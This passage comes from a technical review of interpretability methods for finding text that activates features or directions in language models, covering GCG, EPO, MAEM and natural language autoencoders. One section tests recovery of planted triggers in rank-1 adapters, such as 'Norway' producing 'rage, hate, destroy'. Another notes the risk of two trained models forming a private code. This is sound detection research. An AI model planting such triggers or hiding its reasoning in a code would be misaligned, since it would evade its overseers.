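*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use, reveal more about how the model works and are more likely to represent a general pattern. Its benchmark includes a task with 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, in which a method must find a prompt that strongly activates the feature and has a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The task sets a lower limit because text with a very low cross-entropy often just repeats a word.

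Two extensions of EPO can change several tokens together, which helps when no single swap improves the prompt. Standard EPO has particular trouble with two-token words, because replacing only one of the tokens usually leaves nonsense. EPO-Assist regularly gives the current prompts to GPT-4o, which writes new variations. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations, along with a random selection of others, and has a second language model fill in the rest. Among prompts in the permitted range, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than standard EPO on 60% of features, and EPO-Assist did so on 57%.

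Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency is necessary for visualising features. The direct comparisons between GCG and EPO seem to conflict, but they don't measure the same thing:

| Source | Targets | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardoso and colleagues | 486 SAE features | Activation, however unnatural the prompt | GCG ahead on 63.2% |
| Graham and colleagues | SAE features | Highest activation on any token, cross-entropy 3–9 | EPO ahead on 92.4% |
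| Graham and colleagues | SAE features | Mean activation over all tokens, cross-entropy 3–9 | GCG ahead on 68.4% |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues | 64 activation vectors from real text | Cosine similarity after subtracting the mean activation | No clear difference |

The 92.4% depends partly on the fluency filter. GCG produced a prompt in the permitted range for only 80 of the 102 Gemma features for which Graham and colleagues give detailed statistics. But even without the filter, EPO's prompts had a higher average activation, at 3.33 times the highest corpus value compared with 2.18 times for GCG. The number of attempts may account for some of the difference, because Cardoso and colleagues counted the best of six independent GCG prompts per feature, which is a considerable advantage when results vary as much as GCG's.

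De Schamphelaere and colleagues let both methods test almost the same number of candidates for each target. GCG scored slightly higher on the similarity that both were maximising, but its lead disappeared when the mean activation was subtracted. EPO's strings were much more fluent, with little or no loss of similarity. Their cross-entropy was 4.91 per token, against 13.22 for GCG's, which is about the level of random tokens. EPO needed 3.4 times as much computing as GCG, and both were far slower than the trained generator that the researchers were testing. EPO's strings were not especially close to their targets. In all four examples that the paper prints, the best passage from a corpus of 10 million tokens was closer, with a similarity of 0.58 against 0.45 in the example about research funding. A whole activation vector depends on much more of the context than a typical SAE feature does,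 and changing one token at a time may be a poor way to build that context.

Cardoso and colleagues argue against fluency penalties by testing two possible benefits. One is that a penalty might help the search by steering it away from gibberish where it would get stuck. They added penalties with $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 9 to GCG and ran it on the 50 mostly difficult features. Larger penalties gave lower activations. This is good evidence that a constant penalty doesn't help GCG reach higher activations on features like these, but weaker evidence about a penalty that starts small and grows, like the one in ADAPT.

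Fluent prompts might also be easier to interpret. Three raters, including one of the paper's authors, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations relative to the corpus tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Adding a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ made no significant difference to the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's.

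The penalty in this test may have been too weak. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings suit activations on about the same scale as the cross-entropy. Most of the rated features came from the late layers of Gemma 2 2B, where activations tend to be much higher than in earlier layers. If a feature's activation can reach 100, then lowering the cross-entropy from 13 to 4 with $\lambda = 1$ improves the objective by only 9, so a gibberish prompt with an activation of 100 still scores higher than a fluent one with 90. The paper doesn't report how fluent the rated prompts were. ADAPT's success isn't evidence against fluency either, because ADAPT has its own penalty and takes many of its tokens from the model's predictions.

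The raters saw a description of each feature and its top corpus examples alongside the prompts, so they were judging whether a known pattern was visible, which is easier than discovering an unknown one from the prompt alone. A prompt that activated the feature through a pattern missing from the corpus could have received a low score, even though finding such patterns is a main reason to optimise prompts. The correlation may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers added ten features for which the search had found higher activations than the corpus examples, and this widened the range of activations.

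The evidence that fluent prompts are better guides to a feature is no more direct. Graham and colleagues found that human ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94), which supports cross-entropy as a measure of fluency but doesn't show that fluent prompts are better guides. For one feature, the corpus examples suggested recent celebrities, but the EPO methods got higher activations with famous people from the past. They also found that another feature, whose published description was misleading, responds mostly to the number "1". It is unclear whether unfluent prompts would have revealed the same patterns.

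Gibberish may also put the model in an unusual state. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) used GCG to make gibberish prompts that had nearly the same effect on a model's output as ordinary sentences. The gibberish prompts relied on rarer tokens, and a simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a small number of the model's activations. These prompts were meant to reproduce outputs, so the result may not apply to prompts that activate a single feature, but it is a reason to check whether a feature found through gibberish behaves the same way in ordinary text.

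An unfluent prompt can still be informative if one knows which of its tokens matter. When Melamed and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, a single token usually had far more effect than any other, and the same was true of natural prompts. Thompson and colleagues replaced the token at each position with 32 alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell. If every alternative causes a large drop, the feature depends on that exact token. If only a few do, those alternatives may suppress the feature, as "Montreal" did in the attention example.

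## Training a language model to write activating text

Prompt optimisation has to start again for every feature. An alternative is to train a language model that takes a feature's direction as input and writes text that activates the feature. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each attempt at a new feature only requires generating a short passage. The text is also likely to be fluent, even without a penalty for gibberish. However, the generator is limited by what it learned in training, so it can fail on whole classes of features or show only part of what a feature responds to.

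### InversionView

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, trained a generator for a closely related problem. They wanted to know what information an activation vector contains, and their answer is whatever the inputs that produce nearly the same vector have in common. For a vector $z$, these inputs are

$$B_\epsilon(z) = \{\, x : \min_t D(h_t(x), z) \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ a cutoff that the researcher chooses. If every sentence about John gives nearly the same vector, and sentences about other people don't, then the vector encodes that the subject is John.

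There are too many possible inputs to list, so Huang and colleagues trained a second language model, the decoder, to reconstruct an input from its vector $z$. This training rewards only the original input, although many other inputs usually produce vectors close to $z$. To get more variety, they added noise to the vector and sampled at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more common. They then ran the original model on every sample and measured how far the resulting vector was from $z$.

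One test model takes strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and outputs how often the letter after the bar occurs before it, in this case 8. For an input with "g" after the bar and three g's before it, the vector before the first MLP was close to those of other inputs with "g" after the bar, whether the count was three or four. After the MLP, only inputs with a count of three were close. In the next layer, the vector mostly encoded the count and not the letter, since inputs with "c" or "m" after the bar were also close if their count was three.

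Running the model on each sample shows whether it belongs to the set, but the samples may still miss parts of the set. If the decoder never writes some kinds of input in the set, the vector will seem to encode more than it does. Huang and colleagues checked for such gaps in one case study by listing inputs exhaustively, and also tried inputs designed to contradict their interpretations. They adjusted $\epsilon$ until the samples had something coherent in common, so that coherence is weaker evidence.

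InversionView starts from a vector that some input produced and looks for inputs whose vectors match all of it. Activating a feature only requires one number to be high, and a dead feature has no activating input to start from. Huang and colleagues also trained each decoder on text suited to the task, and their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

### How MAEM works

In November 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues extended the idea to arbitrary directions with a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). They made it by fine-tuning a copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and they study only layer 42 of the frozen original.

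The direction $v$ enters the generator at a placeholder token in the prompt. If $r$ is the residual stream at that token after the second layer, the generator continues from

$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The added vector has the same length as $r$, so the original length of $v$ makes no difference. The generator then writes text one token at a time, as usual.

Training has two stages. The first is supervised and uses 8 million pairs, each consisting of a direction and a text. Half of the directions are activations from web text, paired with the 8 to 64 tokens that led up to them. The other half are encoder and decoder directions from an SAE with about 2 million features, paired with the corpus passages that activate the feature most. The generator learns to use the injected vector, but, as in InversionView, it is trained to reproduce the particular text in each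 pair.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The generator writes eight texts for each direction, the frozen model reads them, and each text earns a reward based on its best token:

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big).$$

Training makes high-reward texts more probable and low-reward ones less so. During training, the maximum covers only the last 16 tokens, and each token after the eighth lowers the reward by 0.00025, so a text of 108 tokens loses 0.025. With 2,048 directions per step and 300 steps, the frozen model scored about 4.9 million texts. The reward comes from the frozen model's activations, so nobody had to label directions or judge texts.

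### Results on activations

The first test used activations from random positions in web text that the generator had not seen. De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtracted the mean activation before calculating the cosine, so that what all activations share would not raise the scores. Over 400 targets, the average cosine was 0.80 for a single sample and 0.87 for the best of 64 samples, compared with 0.60 for the best passage from a 10-million-token corpus. In another set of 486 targets, where all the scores were slightly lower, a single sample scored higher on average than the best corpus passage for 92% of targets. The two prompt optimisers, GCG and EPO, reached about 0.4 on 64 of these targets.

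A larger corpus would have done better, since each doubling in size added about 0.025. If this trend continued, corpus search would need roughly 1.75 billion tokens to match a single sample in the second set, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't search beyond 10 million.

The samples also suggest what the activation does and doesn't encode. One target came from an article in which a researcher explains that milk from different mothers contained different things. MAEM generated "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria", which had a cosine of 0.88, compared with 0.47 for the best corpus passage. The generated text keeps the mothers and the variation between them but doesn't mention milk, so milk presumably contributed relatively little to the vector.

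MAEM was trained only on English web text and directions from an English SAE. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared it with corpus search in 21 other languages and domains, giving the search up to 10 million tokens from the same domain. MAEM was better in 12, worse in seven, and not clearly different in two. Its high-scoring texts are not always in the target's language. For Greek targets, a language classifier labelled only 36% of MAEM's best texts as Greek, compared with 84% of the best corpus passages. The classifier may be less accurate on short texts, or text in another language may produce nearly the same activation. At least one Czech target had a high-scoring text in Polish.

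### Results on SAE features

To activate an SAE feature, MAEM receives its encoder direction $e_i$. The weighted sum that has to clear the feature's threshold can be written as

$$z_i = \lVert e_i \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos(e_i, h) + b_i,$$

so a higher cosine usually means a higher activation, but the length of the residual stream matters too. If $e_i$ has length 1 and $b_i$ is zero, a cosine of 0.30 with a stream of length 80 gives 24, while a cosine of 0.25 with a stream of length 100 gives 25. MAEM's training would prefer the first text, although the second activates the feature more.

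De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 features from an SAE not used in training. They took 128 from each of four groups, grouped by how often the features activate in a corpus. The table gives the chance that at least one sample activates the feature.

| Features | 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 50% | 62% | 76% |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Third quarter | 97% | 98% | 99% |
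| Most frequent quarter | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| All | 83% | 89% | 94% |

With eight samples, MAEM produced text that activated about 30% of features more strongly than anything in the 10-million-token corpus. Corpus search found a stronger example for the rest, though often not by much. For the median feature, MAEM reached 88% of the corpus maximum.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also ran a control that the revival experiment lacked. They compared each feature's response to texts written for it with its response to texts written for other features. Of 1,998 features that activate somewhere in a corpus, about 91% responded more strongly to their own texts, and the median ratio of the two responses was 5.3. Most of the successes therefore depend on the direction that MAEM received.

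De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run GCG on the 512 features, so these results don't show that MAEM activates SAE features better than prompt optimisation does. In an earlier test with other features and another version of the generator, GCG reached higher cosines. MAEM's clearest advantage is speed. It writes 64 texts in about 3.4 seconds of GPU time, while GCG took 275 seconds per target in the test on activations.

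### Steering vectors and planted triggers

MAEM was not trained on steering vectors, so steering vectors test whether it works on new kinds of direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a vector for each of 334 concepts by subtracting the mean activation on 48 texts without the concept from the mean on 48 texts with it. A language model then read eight of MAEM's texts and picked the concept from ten options. It was right for 95.8% of the vectors, compared with 85.3% when given a summary of the J-lens's top tokens and 61.4% when given the best corpus passages. With only one text from MAEM, it was right for 93.7%.

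MAEM did worse on concepts from code (70%) and mathematics (42%), but these were hard to identify even from real examples. It also did poorly on some concepts about the form of the text. For "structured lists", all 64 samples were lists, but the items were political and the judge chose an answer based on the politics.

A test with planted triggers gives better evidence about inputs because the right answer is known. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 rank-1 adapters, small modifications that make the model produce certain words after a trigger. For example, one adapter makes it produce "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". The trigger is an ordinary word in 32 adapters and a three-digit code in the other 16. Each adapter has a read vector, whose dot product with the layer's input determines how strongly the adapter acts, and a write vector, which determines what it adds. The read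 vector should therefore lead to the trigger, and the write vector to the planted words, or payload. For comparison, a corpus search covered 10 million 32-token passages.

| Direction and target | Texts by MAEM that name the target | Corpus passages that name the target |
|---|---|---|
| Read vector, trigger word | 69% | 49% |
| Read vector, numeric code | 0% | 5% |
| Write vector, payload of a trigger word | 85% | 2% |
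| Write vector, payload of a numeric code | 21% | 2% |

The 69% is an upper bound because De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both signs of the read vector and kept the one whose texts named the trigger more often. The sign is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both vectors leaves an adapter unchanged. Counting the texts for both signs gives 35%. With the numeric codes, about a quarter of the texts contained a number, but none contained the right one.

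In this test, 85% of MAEM's texts for the write vectors of the word-triggered adapters named the payload, although few of them can have activated the vectors strongly. MAEM's best text out of 16 had an average cosine of 0.066, about the same as the best corpus passages reached for random directions (0.065). For the read vectors, the best corpus passages had a higher average cosine than MAEM's best texts (0.275 against 0.232) but named the trigger less often. MAEM had apparently learned to write about a topic associated with the direction even when it could not write text that activated the direction strongly. Such text can be useful, but it is closer to a description than to an activating example.

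The topic of the text can also come from the adapter's payload. About 20% of the texts written from the read vectors of word-triggered adapters named the payload. In an earlier run, where all the triggers appeared in the same sentence frame, one adapter had the trigger "lighthouse" and a payload about volcanoes, and MAEM wrote about volcanoes when given its read vector. A reader who took that text as an example of the input would have misidentified the trigger.

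### The features it misses

For 33 of the 512 SAE features, none of the 64 samples caused any activation. Most of the difficulty is with rare features, and it isn't specific to one SAE. On the 2-million-feature SAE that MAEM had not trained on, eight samples activated features in the rarest quarter 18% of the time and those in the most frequent quarter 79% of the time.

In the larger set of 1,998 features, failures were concentrated among the rarest features. Eight samples activated 42% of features in the rarest tenth, 74% in the next tenth, and between 91% and 98% in all the others. The failing features still had a median of 2,760 activations in a 61-million-token corpus, so corpus search could easily have found examples.

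MAEM's failure rate also varied with the type of feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues sorted the features by what their corpus passages had in common, without using the results. MAEM failed on 1.6% of features for a topic and 4.5% of those for a word, but on 25% of features for lists and tables, 34% of those for copying earlier text, and 38% of those for templates. The last three types depend on where a token stands in a larger structure. MAEM failed about as often on features that peak on punctuation, digits or whitespace as on the rest.

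De Schamphelaere and colleagues continued supervised training on passages that activate the features MAEM had missed. MAEM learned to activate 26 of these features but could no longer activate 304 that it had activated before. In another attempt, it did slightly worse even on the features in the new training data.

One conjecture is that some features' directions don't contain enough information to determine the context in which the features activate. For example, the direction of a feature for the line break at the end of a table row might be enough for a generator to write the line break, but not the table that has to come before it. If so, any model given only the direction should have trouble with these features.

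In support of this, a language model that was given 16 corpus passages instead of the direction activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter of features with eight texts, against 62.4% for MAEM on the same features. So suitable texts can be written for many of the features that MAEM misses. However, the passages could be an easier starting point, because the language model can imitate them. The failed retraining is also weak evidence, since it made MAEM worse on features it could handle before and may have been a bad way to train.

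A feature's direction and the frozen model together determine the feature's activation on every possible text. The direction can therefore under-determine the context only for a generator that doesn't consult the model while it writes. Running a prompt optimiser such as GCG, which uses both the direction and the model, on the missed features would show whether their inputs can be recovered without a corpus. The conjecture also predicts that other models trained to interpret single directions will do badly on the same features, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not test this.

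### Strong examples, narrow descriptions

Even when MAEM activates a feature, its texts can be too similar to show the full pattern. For each feature, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave a language model the 16 most strongly activating of 64 MAEM texts and asked it to describe what activates the feature. The descriptions were usually accurate but too narrow. When the same model used them to classify unseen corpus passages, it correctly identified 38% of the activating passages and 99% of the non-activating ones. With descriptions based on corpus passages, it correctly identified 71% and 91%.

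For one feature, the MAEM texts that activated it most strongly were variations on "The analysis identified dozens of known compounds", and the description based on them was "computational analyses that find known and novel compounds". The corpus passages mentioned genes for epilepsy and the target of a cancer drug, and the description based on them was "reporting scientific discoveries", which is broader and more accurate.

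The reward probably contributes to the lack of variety, because it scores each text separately and gives no credit for differences between texts. Once the generator finds a phrasing that works, training gives it little incentive to try others. Choosing the 16 most varied of the 64 texts instead of the 16 strongest raised the share of accepted passages only from 38% to 40%, so most of the missing variety was not in the 64 texts to begin with.

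The comparison favours corpus search because the test passages also came from a corpus and the corpus examples contained almost twice as much text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run the reverse test, which would use descriptions from corpus passages to predict the activations on MAEM's texts. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap would remain in a neutral test, though the gap is large (38% versus 71%).

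### Describing an activation in words

A model can also learn to describe an activation instead of writing text that produces it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $d$ of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. If its output is $\hat{h}(d)$, training minimises the average of

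$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(d) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns from this error directly, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the study explained 60–80% of the variance, so the squared error was 20–40% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the mean activation.

Anthropic writes in its summary of the work that a reconstructor is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so descriptions cannot be checked directly. But a small reconstruction error shows only that the reconstructor can use the description, not that the description is true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on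 summaries written by Claude. They found little sign of a code afterwards, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French increased the error only slightly.

False claims are a more practical problem. When the NLA was given activations from a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific source the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, but the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied so much that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

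A text from MAEM is easier to check than a description such as "Korean court history", because one run of the frozen model gives the text's activation without a judge or a second trained model. To test the description, someone has to decide which texts it covers and run the model on many of them, so the result depends partly on those decisions.

The single run does not show which part of the text matters. In one test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave MAEM the activation at the end of an unfinished sentence about the capital of the largest island nation. Seven of its eight texts were quiz questions that named Indonesia, the correct country, which the original sentence did not name. The cosine was near zero at the word "Indonesia" and peaked at the final "at", as in the original sentence. An NLA trained for the same model produced texts that named Australia or New Zealand instead, and these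 reached similar cosines. The cosine therefore did not distinguish the right country from the wrong ones, so it cannot confirm that MAEM recovered the model's intermediate step.

The NLA's outputs named the unstated intermediate step for 82% of all 92 questions of this kind, compared with 50% for MAEM, although the NLA's outputs were about four times as long. On the 334 steering vectors, the two methods scored about the same, with 92.8% for the NLA and 95.8% for MAEM.

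The NLA's descriptions of SAE features were almost useless for predicting activations. A language model that used them directly to sort corpus passages accepted only 7% of the activating ones, and its overall accuracy was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because the NLA was trained on complete activations, each from a specific point in a text, whereas a feature's encoder direction is only one component of many such activations.

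## How frequency and ease of learning weight the candidate patterns

A feature's output effect often fits several input patterns, but a search finds some of them far more often than others. In a comment, nostalgebraist attributed this to how often a pattern occurs and how easily a network learns to respond to it. The formula below makes that claim easier to examine. It is a reconstruction, since nostalgebraist didn't write one, and no published method seems to compute it.

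### The formula

If the candidate patterns don't overlap, the share of pattern $p$ among a feature's observed activations is proportional to

$$q(p) \times l(p) \times a(p).$$

Here $q$ is the frequency of the pattern in the searched text, $l$ is the degree to which training made the network respond to it (from 0 to 1), and $a$ is the average size of the response. The share is a fraction of the feature's total activation, so an activation of 10 counts twice as much as one of 5.

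The following example uses invented numbers. A feature promotes " magnetic" and similar words, and it responds equally strongly to three patterns in materials science text. The frequencies are per million tokens.

| Pattern | $l$ | Frequency in corpus 1 | Share | Frequency in corpus 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" before a noun phrase | 0.9 | 40 | 88% | 1 | 9% |
| The start of a title | 0.6 | 8 | 12% | 8 | 49% |
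| A keyword list | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5% | 40 | 41% |

In the first corpus, the products are 36, 4.8 and 0.2. Someone who read 20 random activations would have a 91% chance of seeing no keyword list, and would probably call this a feature for "the". In the second corpus, which might be a bibliographic database, the products are 0.9, 4.8 and 4.0, and the same person would call it a feature for titles and keywords.

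Both searches use the same network. Training has already fixed how a pattern's frequency in the training data affects $l$ and $a$, but the researcher can still change the pattern's frequency in the searched text. Such a change may explain why van der Ben and colleagues saw the same Pythia feature described as bacteria on the Pile and as computer viruses on code.

Once somebody has named a pattern, the effect of the corpus is easy to remove by averaging the feature's activation over all occurrences of the pattern. This average is $l \times a$, which doesn't depend on $q$. The method works only if the pattern is described narrowly enough. The average for "the" in general would still differ between corpora, because they contain different amounts of materials science. Averaging also can't help with patterns that nobody has thought of.

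When a search keeps only the top passages, the formula understates the importance of response size, because a rare pattern with slightly higher activations can push a common one off the list. For such a list, $a$ should be replaced by the probability that a response exceeds the cutoff.

If $l$ is the fraction of a pattern's occurrences that activate the feature, the formula is true by definition. It predicts something only if one can estimate $l$ without measuring the feature, for example from how hard the pattern is to learn.

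Researchers have measured or controlled some of these quantities, but for whole features rather than for the individual patterns that activate a feature. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks the features of three SAEs by how often they activate. In the middle of the ranking, frequency falls roughly as a power of the rank, with exponents between −1.0 and −1.2. At −1.2, the 1,000th feature activates about 4,000 times less often than the first. The mean squared activation, which reflects both frequency and size, falls at a similar rate. If the two rankings put features in roughly the same order, frequency varies much more across features than response size does. *SynthSAEBench* gives each artificial feature a probability of being active and a typical size, which are close to $q$ and $a$. Neither study includes a factor for ease of learning.

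### Frequency in the network's training data

The most direct measurements of training frequency concern factual knowledge. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they counted how often the two parts of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. They also studied GPT-J, using counts from the Pile.

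For each relation, they fitted a linear map

$$o \approx W s + b$$

from the vector $s$ of the subject, taken at a middle layer, to the vector $o$ from which the model predicts the answer. To test a map, they used it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the fraction of such edits that work.

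The score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). This fits nostalgebraist's wording, which was about how often an input occurs with a given output, not how often the input occurs overall. A correlation of 0.82 accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, so other influences, including ease of learning, could explain some of the rest.

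Scores were typically above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter how early in training this happened, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the rate. A count of 1,000 is one co-occurrence per 41 million tokens at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, but one per 2 billion at the end of training, after 2 trillion.

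Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The causality score in OLMo-7B was 44%, but the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. It had learned most of these facts without representing them through one linear map, so a method that looks for directions could miss a rare pattern that the model handles well.

All of this is correlational. Merullo and colleagues did not change the frequency of any fact, and frequent relations may also be simpler ones.

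### Frequency in the SAE's training data

For SAE features, a pattern's frequency in the SAE's own training data is also relevant. Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had a feature in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the last token, and had Sonnet describe what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept.

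The test covered 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest SAE, with about 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features.

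A simple model explains why frequency has this effect. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers concepts that are either present or absent, where concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of samples. Each time a concept is present, the SAE has a loss of 1 if it has no feature for it, and only a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. Adding the feature therefore lowers the average loss by

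$$p_i\,(1 - \lambda),$$

so an SAE with limited space should learn concepts in order of frequency. If the $n$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/n$, as Zipf's law says of words, then an SAE with ten times as many features reaches concepts that are ten times rarer. That is close to what Templeton and colleagues found.

The model assumes that all concepts are equally large in the activations. If their sizes $s_i$ differ, giving concept $i$ a feature reduces the squared error by an amount roughly proportional to $p_i s_i^2$, so a concept that the network represents weakly has to be more common to get a feature.

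A model can have a concept even if the SAE has no feature for it. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The rest may be represented by combinations of other features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on data similar to Sonnet's own training data, so they could not tell which of the two frequencies mattered. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) changed only the SAE's data. They took an SAE for Google's Gemma-2b trained on web text and continued training it on 13.9 million tokens of that text chosen for their similarity to physics papers. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAE on the web text as a whole.

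Muhamed and colleagues then checked which words from physics papers appeared among the ten tokens most promoted by at least one feature. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare words. Gemma was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the SAE's training data. This test measures the tokens that features promote rather than the inputs that activate them, but it shows that the choice of training data affects which features are available to search with. They also tried a loss that gives more weight to examples the SAE reconstructs badly. The resulting SAE covered more rare concepts, but its features were less specific.

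SAEs for vision models have the same problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a feature for birds with purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for it showed such a bird. The paper attributes this to how rare purple underparts are in the SAE's training images. That is plausible, but one failure can't rule out that the vision model itself represents the colour poorly.

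### Simple patterns take up more of the activations

The best evidence on ease of learning comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can control frequency. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report several independent properties (which they call "features") of each input. In the basic experiment, the input was 32 bits. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd.

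Both properties were present in half of the inputs, each had its own output, and the network learned to report both perfectly on new data. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explained. The easy property explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%, according to a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). This tenfold difference in variance means that the easy property shifts the activations about three times as far. In the formula, $l$ is at its maximum for both patterns, but $a$ still differs.

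The same bias appears in single neurons. Most responded to the easy property. Even in neurons that carried information about the hard one, the easy property usually explained more of the activity, especially in the most active neurons. Someone looking for the inputs that most activate such a neuron would probably find the easy pattern and miss the hard one. Yet the network's answers depend just as much on the hard property. The researchers could reverse the network's answer about either property by shifting the activations along that property's direction, and the hard one needed a smaller shift.

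Part of the bias comes from the order in which the network learns the properties. When it learned the hard property first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard property in several ways, each with different intermediate steps. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first and also counted all the variance due to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

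They tested frequency with two easy and two hard properties. One of each kind was present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The rarer property explained less of the variance in the activations, even though the network's outputs were again all correct. Part of this gap arises because the rarer property itself varies less. A property with a frequency of 50% has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and one with a frequency of 10% has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If both shifted the activations equally far, the rarer one would still explain only 36% as much variance. Only a larger gap would show that the network responds less strongly to the rarer property.

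The bias towards simple properties is common but not universal. Convolutional networks all learned an object's colour first, but those with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, ended up mostly representing shape, while the others mostly represented colour. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, the last layer before the output mostly represented a simple property, the type of the first bracket. But the last layer of the encoder, the part that reads the input, mostly represented how deeply the brackets were nested. So a layer doesn't necessarily respond strongly to a pattern that is easy to learn.

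These results concern whole layers of small networks in which the properties had separate outputs. In the case nostalgebraist described, several input patterns require the same output. The bias probably persists there, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The idea that networks learn simple functions first is older. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. It learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest and so contributed 100 times as much to the squared error. "Frequency" here means how quickly a function oscillates as its input changes, not how often a pattern occurs. Every wave was present in every training example, so differences in exposure can't explain the order. But there is no obvious way to calculate this kind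 of frequency for a pattern like "the" in materials science text.

### Estimating ease of learning

Ease of learning is hard to separate from training frequency because a common pattern gives the network more practice. A toy model makes the problem clear. Suppose each occurrence of a pattern in training closes a small fraction $r$ of the remaining gap between the network's current response and a full response. After $n$ occurrences,

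$$l \approx 1 - e^{-rn}.$$

A hard pattern with $r = 0.001$ that occurs 1,000 times has $l \approx 63\%$, and so does an easy one with $r = 0.01$ that occurs 100 times. We can't tell them apart from the final network, because $l$ depends only on $rn$. After 10,000 occurrences, both patterns would have an $l$ of almost 1. In this model, ease of learning matters mainly for rare patterns.

One way to estimate how easy a pattern is to learn is to see when the response to it appears in checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did something similar with crosscoders, which are like SAEs but learn one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. In Pythia-1B, features for specific tokens appeared early, and features for whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, appeared later. Frequency alone can't easily explain this order,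 since a group occurs at least as often as any of its members, so the group features were presumably harder to learn.

In general, the order in which a feature learns to respond to patterns shows which were easier to learn only after correcting for how often each pattern occurs in the training data. Suppose a pattern that occurs 40 times per million tokens reaches half its final response after 1 billion tokens, and one that occurs twice per million does so after 5 billion. The first needed 40,000 occurrences and the second only 10,000, so the second was easier to learn even though it came later. These numbers are invented, but anyone with the checkpoints and the training data could do the calculation. They would also have to recognise the feature at each checkpoint, which may not be possible because its direction may change during training.

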